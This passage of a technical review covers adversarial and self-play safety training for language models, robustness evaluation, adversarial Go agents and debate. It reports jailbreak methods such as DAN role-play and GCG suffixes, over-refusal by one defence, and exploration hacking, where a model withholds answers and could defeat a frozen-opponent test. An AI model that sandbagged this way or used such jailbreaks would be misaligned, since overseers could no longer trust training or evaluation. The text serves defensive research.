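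The defender earns a reward for a safe reply and an equal penalty for a harmful one. It also earns a reward for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and a penalty for answering a harmful prompt or refusing a harmless one. Without harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything. The attacker receives the opposite of both rewards. Two further rewards are not zero-sum. Each role earns one for using the required format, and the attacker earns the other for keeping a harmful request harmful or a harmless request harmless.

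Liu and colleagues prove that if the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt is safe. In the proof, always refusing earns the defender at least zero, whereas an unsafe reply earns −1. If one prompt always led to an unsafe reply, the attacker would use it and the defender would do better by refusing.

The argument does not extend to models that sample their replies at random. Suppose the defender always receives a reward of 0.3 for prompt A, the highest it can get for that prompt. For prompt B, its reply is safe 90% of the time, with a reward of 0.5, and otherwise unsafe, with a reward of −1, so its average reward is 0.35. The attacker prefers A, and the defender gains nothing by improving its replies to B, which the attacker never uses. This is therefore an equilibrium, even though some replies to B are unsafe. The theorem also does not show that training reaches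 an equilibrium, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The reward contains no term for diversity, but a changing defender seems to keep the attacks varied. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used the same tactic. In self-play, the most common tactic accounted for 29.8% of attacks. Self-play improved on an untrained attacker by only 4.1% on a measure of how much the attacks differed in meaning, so it mainly prevented a collapse in diversity.

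Sharing the weights also has a drawback, because training the model to refuse can make it refuse requests to write attacks. The Llama-3.1-8B attacker refused 25.3% of these requests, compared with about 0.1% or less for the Qwen2.5 models.

Liu and colleagues also trained defenders on fixed prompts to see whether the attacker's learning helped. The table gives attack success rates on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, and on DAN prompts, which tell the model to act as a character without rules. Both methods included extra training on ordinary conversations.

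| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, self-play | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Self-play helped every model on WildJailbreak but not on DAN. The original training requests came from a different part of WildJailbreak, so the benefit appeared on the test that was more like the training data. Attacks spread over several messages were even harder to defend against. On a test of 50 harmful behaviours, self-play reduced their success rate against Qwen2.5-14B only from 76% to 66%.

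The training on ordinary conversations was important for helpfulness. Qwen2.5-14B's score on AlpacaEval, which compares its replies with those of a stronger model, fell from 36.9% to 21.0% without this training but rose to 38.1% with it. Even with it, the share of prompts on which the model followed precise instructions fell from 80.4% to 74.3%.

### Separate attacker and defender models

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov et al., 2025) introduces AdvGame, a method in which the attacker and defender have separate weights. The attacker tries to make the defender answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. The game is not zero-sum, because a zero-sum reward would let the attacker win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good refusal nor a helpful answer.

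For each request, the attacker writes two versions and the defender gives two replies to each. A judge model discards versions that change the request's meaning, then picks the better reply to each remaining version. It compares the attacker's two versions using these better replies, so the attacker trains against a slightly improved defender. This resembles the optimistic updates described earlier. Both players then update in the same step. If the defender prefers reply $y_w$ to $y_l$ for prompt $x$, its loss is

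$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_u(y_w\mid x)\,p_0(y_l\mid x)}{p_0(y_w\mid x)\,p_u(y_l\mid x)}\right),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The attacker uses the same formula for its prompts. The loss comes from an objective that penalises each player for moving away from the original model, much as damping pulls the players back in the small games.

Paulus and colleagues prove that the game has a unique equilibrium if the players can choose the probability of every possible text directly. The equilibrium defender's response also depends on the original request and on whether it was harmful, whereas the trained defender receives only the rewritten prompt. The result therefore applies to an easier game than the one used in training.

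Each player generates training samples using a running average of its weights rather than its latest weights. Paulus and colleagues tested this and other choices on Qwen2.5-7B and measured the following attack success rates.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker does not learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores each reply separately | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
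| Samples from the latest weights | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

The learning attacker helped, but stable training and a reliable judge mattered more. Averaging does not always help. In a version that used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method with numerical rewards, sampling from averaged weights raised the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 22.3% to 55.6%. That version's rewards also swung widely and its defender got worse, while the versions that learned from comparisons were stable. Neither self-play paper reports a clear cycle or measures rotation.

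### Cost and unfamiliar attacks

Paulus and colleagues compared several defences on the same tests. The table also includes LifelongSA, which trains an attacker and a defender in turn, freezing one while the other learns. The first three result columns give attack success rates, and the next two give the share of harmless prompts answered. ArenaHard measures the quality of replies to difficult requests. LAT and LifelongSA started from Llama-3-8B, and the others started from Llama-3.1-8B.

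| Defence | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | Harmless, WildJailbreak | Harmless, XSTest | ArenaHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% | 58.6% | 49.3% | 98.8% | 84.4% | 33.6 |
| LAT | 7.0% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 62.0% | 20.7 |
| Self-RedTeam | 14.9% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 72.8% | 75.6% | 13.6 |
| AdvGame | 7.4% | 6.4% | 42.0% | 69.9% | 88.0% | 41.0 |
| LifelongSA | 1.3% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 11.2% | 59.2% | 4.4 |

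LifelongSA had the lowest attack success rates on HarmBench and WildJailbreak and was within a point of LAT on DAN, but it answered only 11.2% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts, so much of its apparent robustness probably comes from refusing too often. LAT and AdvGame were similar on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. AdvGame gave much better replies to ordinary requests, while LAT resisted every DAN prompt. Training against the AdvGame attacker had apparently not prepared the Llama defender for this kind of role-play. The Self-RedTeam row is less certain because Paulus and colleagues trained that model themselves. Liu and colleagues reported that their own Self-RedTeam model answered 93.6% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts.

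AdvGame was also only partly robust to GCG, which uses unreadable suffixes that AdvGame's attacker does not produce. On Qwen2.5-7B, GCG's success rate fell from 61.6% to 25.3%, while PAIR's fell from 45.0% to 7.2%. Attackers have often broken published defences by adapting to them, so all these success rates may understate the risk.

The methods differ more in training compute than in success rates. LAT took less than 12 hours on one GPU. Self-RedTeam took two to four hours on four H200 GPUs, or 8 to 16 GPU-hours. Self-play alone took 44–48% longer than training on fixed prompts. AdvGame had a limit of 48 hours on 16 H200 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Each AdvGame step with 32 requests can require 64 rewritten prompts, 128 replies and 160 judgments, and the models generate the prompts and replies token by token.

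For a developer with one graphics card, embedding or latent attacks are the practical starting point, with XSTest or a similar test to detect excessive refusal. AdvGame needs much more compute, which is worthwhile if the model has to stay helpful, but the training set should also include known attack types that its attacker does not produce, such as role-play and unreadable suffixes. Both self-play papers tested models from 2024 with at most 14 billion weights, so their results may not apply to the much more capable models of 2026.

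## Testing whether the game has been solved

In a minimax game, a loss that has stopped falling is a less reliable sign that training is finished. In ordinary training, it usually means there is little left to gain. But the minimax loss depends on both players, and the defender learns to do well against the attacker it trains with, so the loss can level off while a much more damaging attack is still available.

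### What a flat training curve can mean

The average loss can be the same whether the players have reached a solution or are circling it. In the game $f(u,v)=uv$, suppose the defender controls $u$, the attacker controls $v$, and they move around a circle of radius 0.5 centred on the solution at $(0,0)$. The loss varies between −0.125 and 0.125 and averages zero, which is also its value at the solution. If the attacker can choose any $v$ between −1 and 1, the worst-case loss is $|u|$, so the defender can finish with a worst-case loss anywhere from 0 to 0.5, depending on when training stops.

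The attacker may also have stopped improving. In the earlier game $f(u,v)=uv-(v^2-1)^2$, with $u$ restricted to values between −1 and 1, gradient descent-ascent settles at $u=-1$ and $v\approx0.84$ if the attacker starts near $v=1$. The loss there is −0.93, and neither player can gain by a small move, so the curve is flat. But an attacker that starts at $v=-1$ against the same defender reaches $v\approx-1.11$ and a loss of 1.06. The defender's best choice, $u=0$, would have kept the worst-case loss at 0.

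To help tell these cases apart, a developer can test the current defender against attackers saved earlier in training and against new attackers trained for the purpose.

| Cause of the flat curve | Saved attackers | Fresh attackers |
|---|---|---|
| The players have reached a solution | Little gain | Little gain |
| The players are cycling | Some old attacks work again | Large gain at some or all points in the cycle |
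| The attacker is stuck | Little gain | Large gain from some starting points |

*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo et al., 2026) used saved players to study self-play between language models at OpenAI. The attacker's success rate dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. An average over a long period would hide these swings. Later attackers were better than earlier ones against almost every saved defender, which suggests they were making progress rather than just returning to old strategies. The defender's robustness on held-out tests also rose fairly steadily.

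These results don't rule out a stuck attacker. In preliminary experiments with a single defender, attackers often collapsed onto a narrow class of strategies. Wallace and colleagues found more varied attacks when they used many defenders with different weaknesses. Attackers that trained while the defender stayed fixed did well mainly against that defender and were more likely to rely on a few strategies. A test should therefore use several attackers even if the first one succeeds.

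### Training new attackers against a frozen defender

The most direct test gives the attacker another chance while the defender stands still:

1. Freeze the defender's weights and record its loss under the attacker from training.
2. Train fresh attackers from several starting points, with more computation than the attacker had during training.
3. Measure how much each one raises the loss, using inputs or games that it did not train on.
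4. Repeat the test with attack classes that the defender never trained against.
5. Report the worst result and the computation that produced it.

A classifier trained with ten-step PGD might be tested with a fresh 100-step attack from each of ten random starts. The reported result would be union accuracy, the share of examples the classifier gets right under all ten attacks.

Game researchers call the attacker's gain exploitability and estimate it the same way. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent that plays Liar's Poker, by training opponents against frozen versions of it. The opponents earned about 1.0 units per round against a version with 10,000 training steps, but only about 0.25 against more advanced versions. Self-play had made Solly harder to exploit, but the opponents could still profit.

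Matches between existing agents can miss such weaknesses. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compared agents for a digital card game and found that agents closely matched against each other were 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. The comparison used only one training run per defence, so some of the difference may be chance. In the fighting game Street Fighter, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) froze an agent trained by independent PPO, in which each player learns separately. A new opponent trained until convergence won 96% of the time on one side of the screen and 91% on the other.

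The fourth step matters for language models. When Paulus and colleagues tested their AdvGame version of Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker from training succeeded on only 11.3% of harmful requests, less than half of GCG's success rate against the same model.

Detecting a small gain requires a large sample. A win rate near 50% is uncertain by about three percentage points after 1,000 games, so a fresh attacker's apparent one-point gain may be due to chance.

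### Bounds from attacks and certificates

Let $\hat v$ be the most damaging attack that the test finds. The loss it causes is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, $\Phi(u)$, because an undiscovered attack could do more damage. More searching can raise this bound, but cannot show that it has reached the maximum. A certificate approaches the problem from the other side by proving that no attack in the class can push the loss above some value $B(u)$:

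$$f(u,\hat v)\;\le\;\Phi(u)\;\le\;B(u).$$

One way to compute a certificate is to work out the range of values that each unit in the network can take. Suppose a network receives one number $x$ and answers correctly whenever its margin is positive:

$$m(x)=1.5-\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x).$$

The attacker starts at $x=0$ and can move by up to 1 in either direction. The last two terms together subtract $|x|$, so the lowest possible margin is 0.5 and every attack fails. A search can find the point $x=1$, where the margin is 0.5, but it cannot prove that no lower margin exists.

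A simple certificate treats the two ReLU units separately. Each can output anything from 0 to 1, so the margin is at least 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This bound is valid, but it is negative, so it cannot prove that the network is safe. It is loose because the two units cannot both output 1 for the same input. Treating positive and negative $x$ as separate cases gives the exact minimum margin. But each additional ReLU unit can double the number of cases, so 100 units could produce about $10^{30}$ cases.

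Together, the two kinds of bound give a range for robust accuracy on a test set. Suppose an attack fools a classifier on 450 of 1,000 images and a certificate proves that 300 others are safe. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 55%, with the remaining 250 images undecided. A certificate covers only the class of attacks used in its proof. That class needs a precise mathematical description, so certificates are hard to apply to reworded prompts.

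The duality gap gives a different kind of information. The frozen-defender test estimates the part that comes from the attacker's possible gain, and the rest is what the defender could gain by replying to the current attack. The lowest loss that the defender could achieve against one known attack is never higher than the minimax value. It follows that

$$\Phi(u)-\min_{u'}\Phi(u')\;\le\;\mathrm{DG}(u,v).$$

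An exact gap of 0.1 would therefore guarantee that the defender's worst-case loss is within 0.1 of the best possible. A large gap proves much less, as the earlier table of two classifiers showed. Reducing the defender's part of the gap can also weaken the defence. In the restricted game above, if the attacker plays $v=1$, a defender at $u=0$ can lower the current loss by moving to $u=-1$, but another attack can then cause a loss of 1.06.

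### When a defence hides its gradients

A fresh attacker can fail because the defender is robust, or because the gradient gives the attacker no useful direction. In the second case, called gradient masking, harmful inputs still exist, but a search that follows gradients doesn't reach them.

Rescaling a network's outputs can make gradient-based attacks fail. With two classes and a margin $m$ in favour of the correct one, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. If $m=1$, its slope with respect to the margin is −0.27. Multiplying both outputs by 200 raises the margin to 200 and makes the slope about $-10^{-87}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. Neither FGSM nor PGD then moves the input. The network still gives every input the same label, so its robustness has not changed. An attacker can avoid the problem by minimising the margin directly instead of maximising the cross-entropy.

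Developers rarely do this on purpose, but training can produce similar effects, as in catastrophic overfitting. Several results should make a tester suspicious:

- One large gradient step causes more errors than many small ones with the same budget.
- Random search, or an attack that sees only the classifier's decisions, does better than a gradient attack.
- Attacks copied from another network do more damage than attacks computed against the defender itself.
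- The error stops rising as the budget grows, even when the attacker can replace the whole image.

After 80 rounds of retraining, Hamm and Mehra's classifier showed the third of these symptoms at a budget of 0.4. Finding none of the symptoms doesn't prove that the gradients are useful, since all the attacks in a test may fail for different reasons.

Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) to make such failures less likely. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes. One maximises cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that stays the same if all the network's outputs are multiplied by the same factor. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes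 to square patches of the input and needs no gradients.

Croce and Hein found that some of these attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, but at least one always worked well. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four attacks fail. Its settings are the same for every classifier, which makes results comparable and prevents developers from choosing weak attack settings when they test their own defence.

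Because its settings are fixed, AutoAttack also cannot adapt to an unusual defence. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) notes that the RobustBench leaderboard lists each classifier's best known robust accuracy alongside its AutoAttack result. AutoAttack is therefore a good minimum standard for image classifiers, but a new defence also needs to be tested with attacks designed specifically to break it.

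### Go systems and new attackers

The board game Go provides an unusually thorough example of the frozen-defender test. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, plays far better than people in normal games. But *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2022) describes an adversary trained to play against KataGo that beat it in 97% of games. The adversary led KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captured it. Amateur players can easily beat this adversary, so it won by exploiting a specific weakness in KataGo.

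KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions containing such rings. The defence worked against the original adversary, but Wang and colleagues trained that adversary further, using about 1,155 days of computation on a single V100 graphics card. After that, it won 47% of games.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) examined three defences. The first was ongoing training on selected positions. The second alternated between training the defender and training the attacker for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the original architecture caused the weakness.

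The table shows how often new attackers beat the defended systems. A "visit" is one step in the search a program runs before choosing a move, so more visits mean a longer search. The last column gives the computation used to train the attacker, including any earlier network it started from, as a percentage of that used to train the defender.

| Defence | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's computation |
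|---|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from the same series | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| | 4,096 | 4% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

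All three defences failed, although more search often helped. The attacker needed more computation than the defender only against the vision transformer, which had received relatively little training. Most of the successful attacks still used rings and differed in ways that hardly matter to a person. The 91% result came from a new type of attack, in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and the rule against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing.

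Each defender in the nine-round defence usually beat all the previous attackers when given at least 16 visits of search, probably because its training data still included games from every earlier round. Cycling therefore does not explain why the defence failed. Training gave lasting protection against known attacks but not against new variations. Even for a very capable defender, beating every past attacker was poor evidence that it would beat the next one.

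The attackers from rounds 5, 6 and 8 had low win rates against their own defenders, which could have made those defenders look unusually robust. But the attacker from round 9 beat every defender in the series, even when the defenders searched deeply. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers did badly because they had settled on poor strategies, not because the defences were stronger.

A test needs several starting points because one attacker may stall where another succeeds. The separate attacker stalled at a win rate of 4% against the final defender at 4,096 visits, while the attacker from the main series won 59% of games at the same setting. A tester who tried only the separate attacker might have wrongly concluded that deeper search solved the problem. Further training can also help after a plateau. The original adversary made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before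 it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search.

These results are evidence against the idea that a few rounds of retraining can solve the game, but they don't show that iterated training can never work. The attackers used about 18 times as much computation as the defenders over the nine rounds, which limited the number of rounds. Tseng and colleagues suggest that more varied attackers that need less computation might eventually cover enough strategies. The defences also made attacks harder, particularly against programs that searched deeply.

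*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers so that a network could follow patterns across the whole board. On 24 games from the original adversary, this reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70.4% to 23.9%. But the games were fixed, so the test did not measure how the network would do against an attacker trained to beat it.

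Training KataGo against known attackers did not protect it from a later one. After its developers added positions from two of the new attackers to the training data, one attacker's win rate fell from 65% to 3%, and the other won none of 200 games, down from 91%. The next attacker won 75% of games against the updated program.

### Convergence in debate training

The same problem affects debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot easily assess. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a judge rewards the more convincing one. The hope is that honesty wins because an opponent can expose a false argument. Some theoretical guarantees for debate hold only at an equilibrium, so they don't apply if training stops while one debater could still improve.

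The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists this as an open research problem. AISI's *Learning Theory* explains that such guarantees hold only if training has converged sufficiently, and asks whether learning theory can detect when models are at a local minimum. Detecting this would help, but it would not be enough for a guarantee that requires a global equilibrium. Like the stuck attacker in the restricted game, a debater might be unable to improve through small changes but still be able to win with a very different argument.

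Researchers can look for such an argument by training one player further while keeping its opponent fixed. AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* proposes this test to detect exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids its best answers so that training does not change its behaviour. In a debate, a model might know a counterargument that exposes an error but choose not to use it, leaving the judge with the wrong conclusion. If the fixed player's reward does not fall much, AISI would count this as evidence against exploration hacking.

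However, a player that deliberately avoids exploring could defeat the test by not exploring during the extra training either. Reinforcement learning can make a model use an argument more often only if the model already uses it sometimes. Suppose a debater knows a winning counterargument but uses it in only one debate in a million. The chance that it appears in 100,000 further debates is only about 10%. If it never appears, the frozen opponent's reward stays the same, just as it would if no better argument existed.

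This makes the choice of fresh attacker especially important, since a separately trained model may not avoid the same arguments. AISI suggests sampling many answers from a trusted model and using the best ones to estimate how much a debater should be able to discover. The estimate is only a lower bound, because a weaker trusted model may miss arguments that the debater knows.

Researchers can also check the test by training models to withhold arguments. If further training fails to reveal arguments that researchers know a model is withholding, a stable reward in a real debate is weak evidence of convergence. AISI proposes building such models and asks whether exploration hacking occurs in practice.

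## How much a better solver can improve a defence

If a trained classifier still fails on half of attacked images, a better minimax solver can fix only the failures that the original solver caused. For image classifiers with a standard perturbation budget, most evidence points to other causes, especially a shortage of training data.

### Four causes of robust error

Let $R_{\text{train}}(u)$ be a classifier's error on its training images under the worst attack in the attack class, and let $R_{\text{test}}(u)$ be the same error on new images. A real attacker may also use attacks from outside the class, which gives an error of $R_{\text{real}}(u)$ on new images. Finally, let $R^*$ be the lowest training error that any setting of this network's weights could achieve. Then

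$$R_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{R^*}_{\text{capacity}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{train}}-R^*)}_{\text{solver}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{test}}-R_{\text{train}})}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{(R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{test}})}_{\text{omitted attacks}}.$$

Nobody can compute $R^*$ or find the true worst attack for a deep network, so a developer has to estimate the four parts by experiment.

| Cause | Observation that points to it |
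|---|---|
| Limited capacity | A larger network has a lower training error with the same data and solver |
| Failure to solve the game | A stronger attack raises the training error, or a better solver lowers it without changing the network |
| Failure to generalise | The same strong attack causes more errors on test images than on training images |
| Omitted attacks | Attacks from outside the class cause more errors on the same test images |

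Suppose a strong attack fools a classifier on 20% of training images and 45% of test images, and a second type of attack, omitted from training, raises the test error to 70%. A better solver then lowers the same network's training error under the first attack to 15%. Of the 70 percentage points of test error, the original solver accounts for at least 5, poor generalisation for 25 and the omitted attack for 25. The remaining 15 could come from the network's limited capacity or from incomplete optimisation even with the better solver. If a larger network lowers the training error to 6%, limited capacity probably explains part of those 15 points, although larger networks can also be easier to train.

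The parts are not independent. Solving the game better on the training images can make a classifier worse on new ones.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the original PGD training experiment on CIFAR-10 and cut the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Shortly after the first cut, the error on test images under a ten-step PGD attack reached a low of 43.2%. Further training kept reducing the robust loss on the training images, but the robust test error rose to 51.4%. Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives their results for max-norm attacks, with the final error averaged over the last five epochs.

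| Dataset | Budget | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

These curves suggest that the solver was not the main limit. After the first cut, the defender's loss on the training images kept falling, but the resulting classifier was worse. A solver that reduced this loss faster would probably have reached the same problem sooner.

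A falling training loss could also mean that the attack had stopped working on the training images, as happens in catastrophic overfitting. Running a stronger attack on those images would show whether this had happened. But the ten-step attack caused more errors on test images as training went on, so it had not stopped working in general.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the epoch with the lowest robust error. With it, ordinary PGD training matched TRADES, a newer method that balances clean accuracy against stable predictions under attack. TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4%. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, the error was 44.1% at its lowest and 50.6% at the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match the gains of almost all the newer training algorithms of the time. A comparison between two solvers therefore means little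 if only one uses early stopping.

Rice and colleagues picked the best epoch using the test set, so their lowest errors are slightly too low. Developers can avoid this by choosing the epoch on training images they have set aside. Smoother learning rate schedules, larger networks and penalties on the weights did not remove the overfitting. Only adding unlabelled images improved on early stopping, and not in every case. Robey and colleagues saw no robust overfitting when they trained against BETA, so the attacker's objective may also play a part.

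### More data, then larger networks

The clearest evidence that a shortage of data limits robust accuracy comes from classifiers with the same architecture. RobustBench lists two versions of WideResNet-70-16 from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). The version trained only on the CIFAR-10 images has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, and the one trained with extra images has 65.9%. A 2023 entry with the same architecture and 50 million synthetic images reached 70.7%, though its training method also differed in other ways.

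In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) varied only the share of synthetic images in the training data. The synthetic images were 50 million pictures from a diffusion model, which generates pictures by gradually removing noise. Under a 40-step attack, their vision transformer had a robust accuracy of 56.9% with only original training images, 71.3% with half synthetic, 73.8% with 90% synthetic, and 73.6% with only synthetic images.

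Wu and colleagues also did not use early stopping. They tested the final weights of every run, and longer training still improved the results. This fits the explanation that robust overfitting comes mainly from training on too few different images.

A larger network helps much more when there is enough data to train it. Without extra images, the robust accuracy listed on RobustBench is 56.8% for WideResNet-34-20 and 57.1% for the larger WideResNet-70-16, both from the 2020 paper. With 100 million synthetic images, three networks from another paper reached 58.5%, 63.4% and 66.1%, from smallest to largest. Limited capacity therefore accounted for little of the error on the original dataset and became more important as the data grew.

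Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* that, across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the attack success rate by 13.4% on average, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. But they tested random noise, masks, altered objects and changes of style without searching for the worst perturbation, and most of their models had no adversarial training, so their figures do not measure how well a defender has solved the minimax game.

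### A fitted limit near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how the robust loss on CIFAR-10 falls as the network and the dataset grow. For synthetic images of a given quality, one of their formulas is

$$L(W,D)=\frac{A}{W^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}+E.$$

Here $W$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other quantities are constants fitted to the results. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but $E$ stays the same. Better synthetic images reduce both $B$ and $E$. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the formula to WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights, trained on 5 to 100 million images.

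Under the formula, a developer with good synthetic images should increase the weights and the images at about the same rate, using about 9 times as many weights and 11 times as many images for 100 times as much computation. The previous record holder, with 267 million weights, was too large for its data and reached 70.7%. With the same training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network with 79 million weights on more images, and it reached 71.6%. Their largest run used more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations and reached 73.7%.

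The fitted curve levels off near 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect synthetic images. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors. This is up to a billion times the computation of their largest run, so the exact figure is very uncertain. The curve also describes only one family of networks, trained with ten-step PGD. The fitted constants already include any error from this attack search, so the study cannot show how much a better solver would help.

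To investigate the limit, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 of 10,000 test images on which their best network failed under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 tried to classify the attacked versions. The three people would have averaged 90.5% on the whole test set, assuming they would have correctly classified the remaining images, which they did not look at. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the object in their label, and some clearly showed a different object. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy was 79.5% and the human estimate was 96.5%.

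A study with three participants, all from the research team, gives only a rough estimate. But the invalid images show that an attack class can be too large as well as too small. If a perturbation changes an image of a horse so that people see a different animal, a classifier that keeps the label "horse" is arguably wrong. No solver can remove this part of the error, and trying to remove it would train the classifier to disagree with people.

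### Benchmark results in 2026

In April 2026, the network from Bartoldson and colleagues led RobustBench on CIFAR-10 with 73.7% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed it first in June. The second-place entry, MeanSparse, is the same network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal activations. It scored 75.3% under AutoAttack but only 73.1% under an attack that approximates the gradient of the added operation. Wu and colleagues reported 75.0% under AutoAttack for a larger vision transformer, which was not on the leaderboard.

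*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the highest RobustBench score on ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, was 62.1%. The model is another MeanSparse classifier, and it was tested with AutoAttack alone, so an adapted attack might lower the score, as one did on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) had already reported 71.0% under AutoAttack for a transformer with a billion weights, trained on more than a billion images. The leaderboard therefore doesn't include all the best results, and in July 2026 its newest model was from 2024.

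Robustness also still reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared robust classifiers with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet. The minimax objective includes only the loss under the worst attack, so solving it more exactly won't necessarily close this gap.

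### Three ways to spend a fixed budget

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison of more attack steps, a larger network and more data. They trained first on small images with a weak attack, then for a shorter time on full-size images with three attack steps.

Their recipe trained a transformer called ViT-L/16 on 256 million small images with one attack step each, then on 38.4 million full-size images with three. These counts include repeats, because training goes through the dataset more than once. The first stage takes two pairs of forward and backward passes per image, or 512 million pairs. The second takes four pairs per image, or 154 million, and each pair takes about four times as much computation because the images have four times as many pixels. Together, the two stages take as much computation as about 1.13 billion pairs on small images.

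Suppose a developer can use 2.2 billion pairs, about twice as many. The table lists the options and their robust accuracy on ImageNet under a 20-step PGD attack.

| Use of the budget | Equivalent pairs of passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 1.13 billion | 55.0% |
| Five attack steps in the first stage | 2.15 billion | About 55% (estimate) |
| Larger network, ViT-H/14, with two attack steps in the first stage | 3.8 billion | 54.8% |
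| Larger dataset, 789 million images in the first stage | 2.19 billion | 58.3% |

Training on more data was clearly the best choice. The larger network, ViT-L/16, exceeded the budget by a wide margin and brought no improvement, but it reached a robust accuracy of 60.5% when Wang and colleagues trained it on the larger dataset. This fits the earlier pattern on CIFAR-10. The estimate for five attack steps assumes that ViT-L/16 behaves like the smaller ViT-B/16, whose robust accuracy was 52.5% with either one or three steps in the first stage.

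Both the source and the number of the new images matter. Switching to the larger dataset without adding training passes raised the accuracy of ViT-L/16 from 55.0% to 56.1%. Training on it for longer added the remaining 2.2 points.

On CIFAR-10, with synthetic data already plentiful, a larger network and longer training gave similar gains. Wu and colleagues started from a vision transformer with 71.3% robust accuracy. With about three times the computation, a larger network reached 72.2% and longer training reached 72.5%. Doing both, with much more computation, gave their best result of 75.0%.

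Extra attack steps are worth the added training time until the search is good enough. In the second stage on ImageNet, robust accuracy was 50.6% with one step, 52.3% with two and 52.5% with three. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* reports a much larger gain for WideResNet-34 on CIFAR-10, where going from two steps to ten raised robust accuracy from 47.3% to 53.7% and made training 3.6 times as long. The best one-step method in that comparison reached 50.1%.

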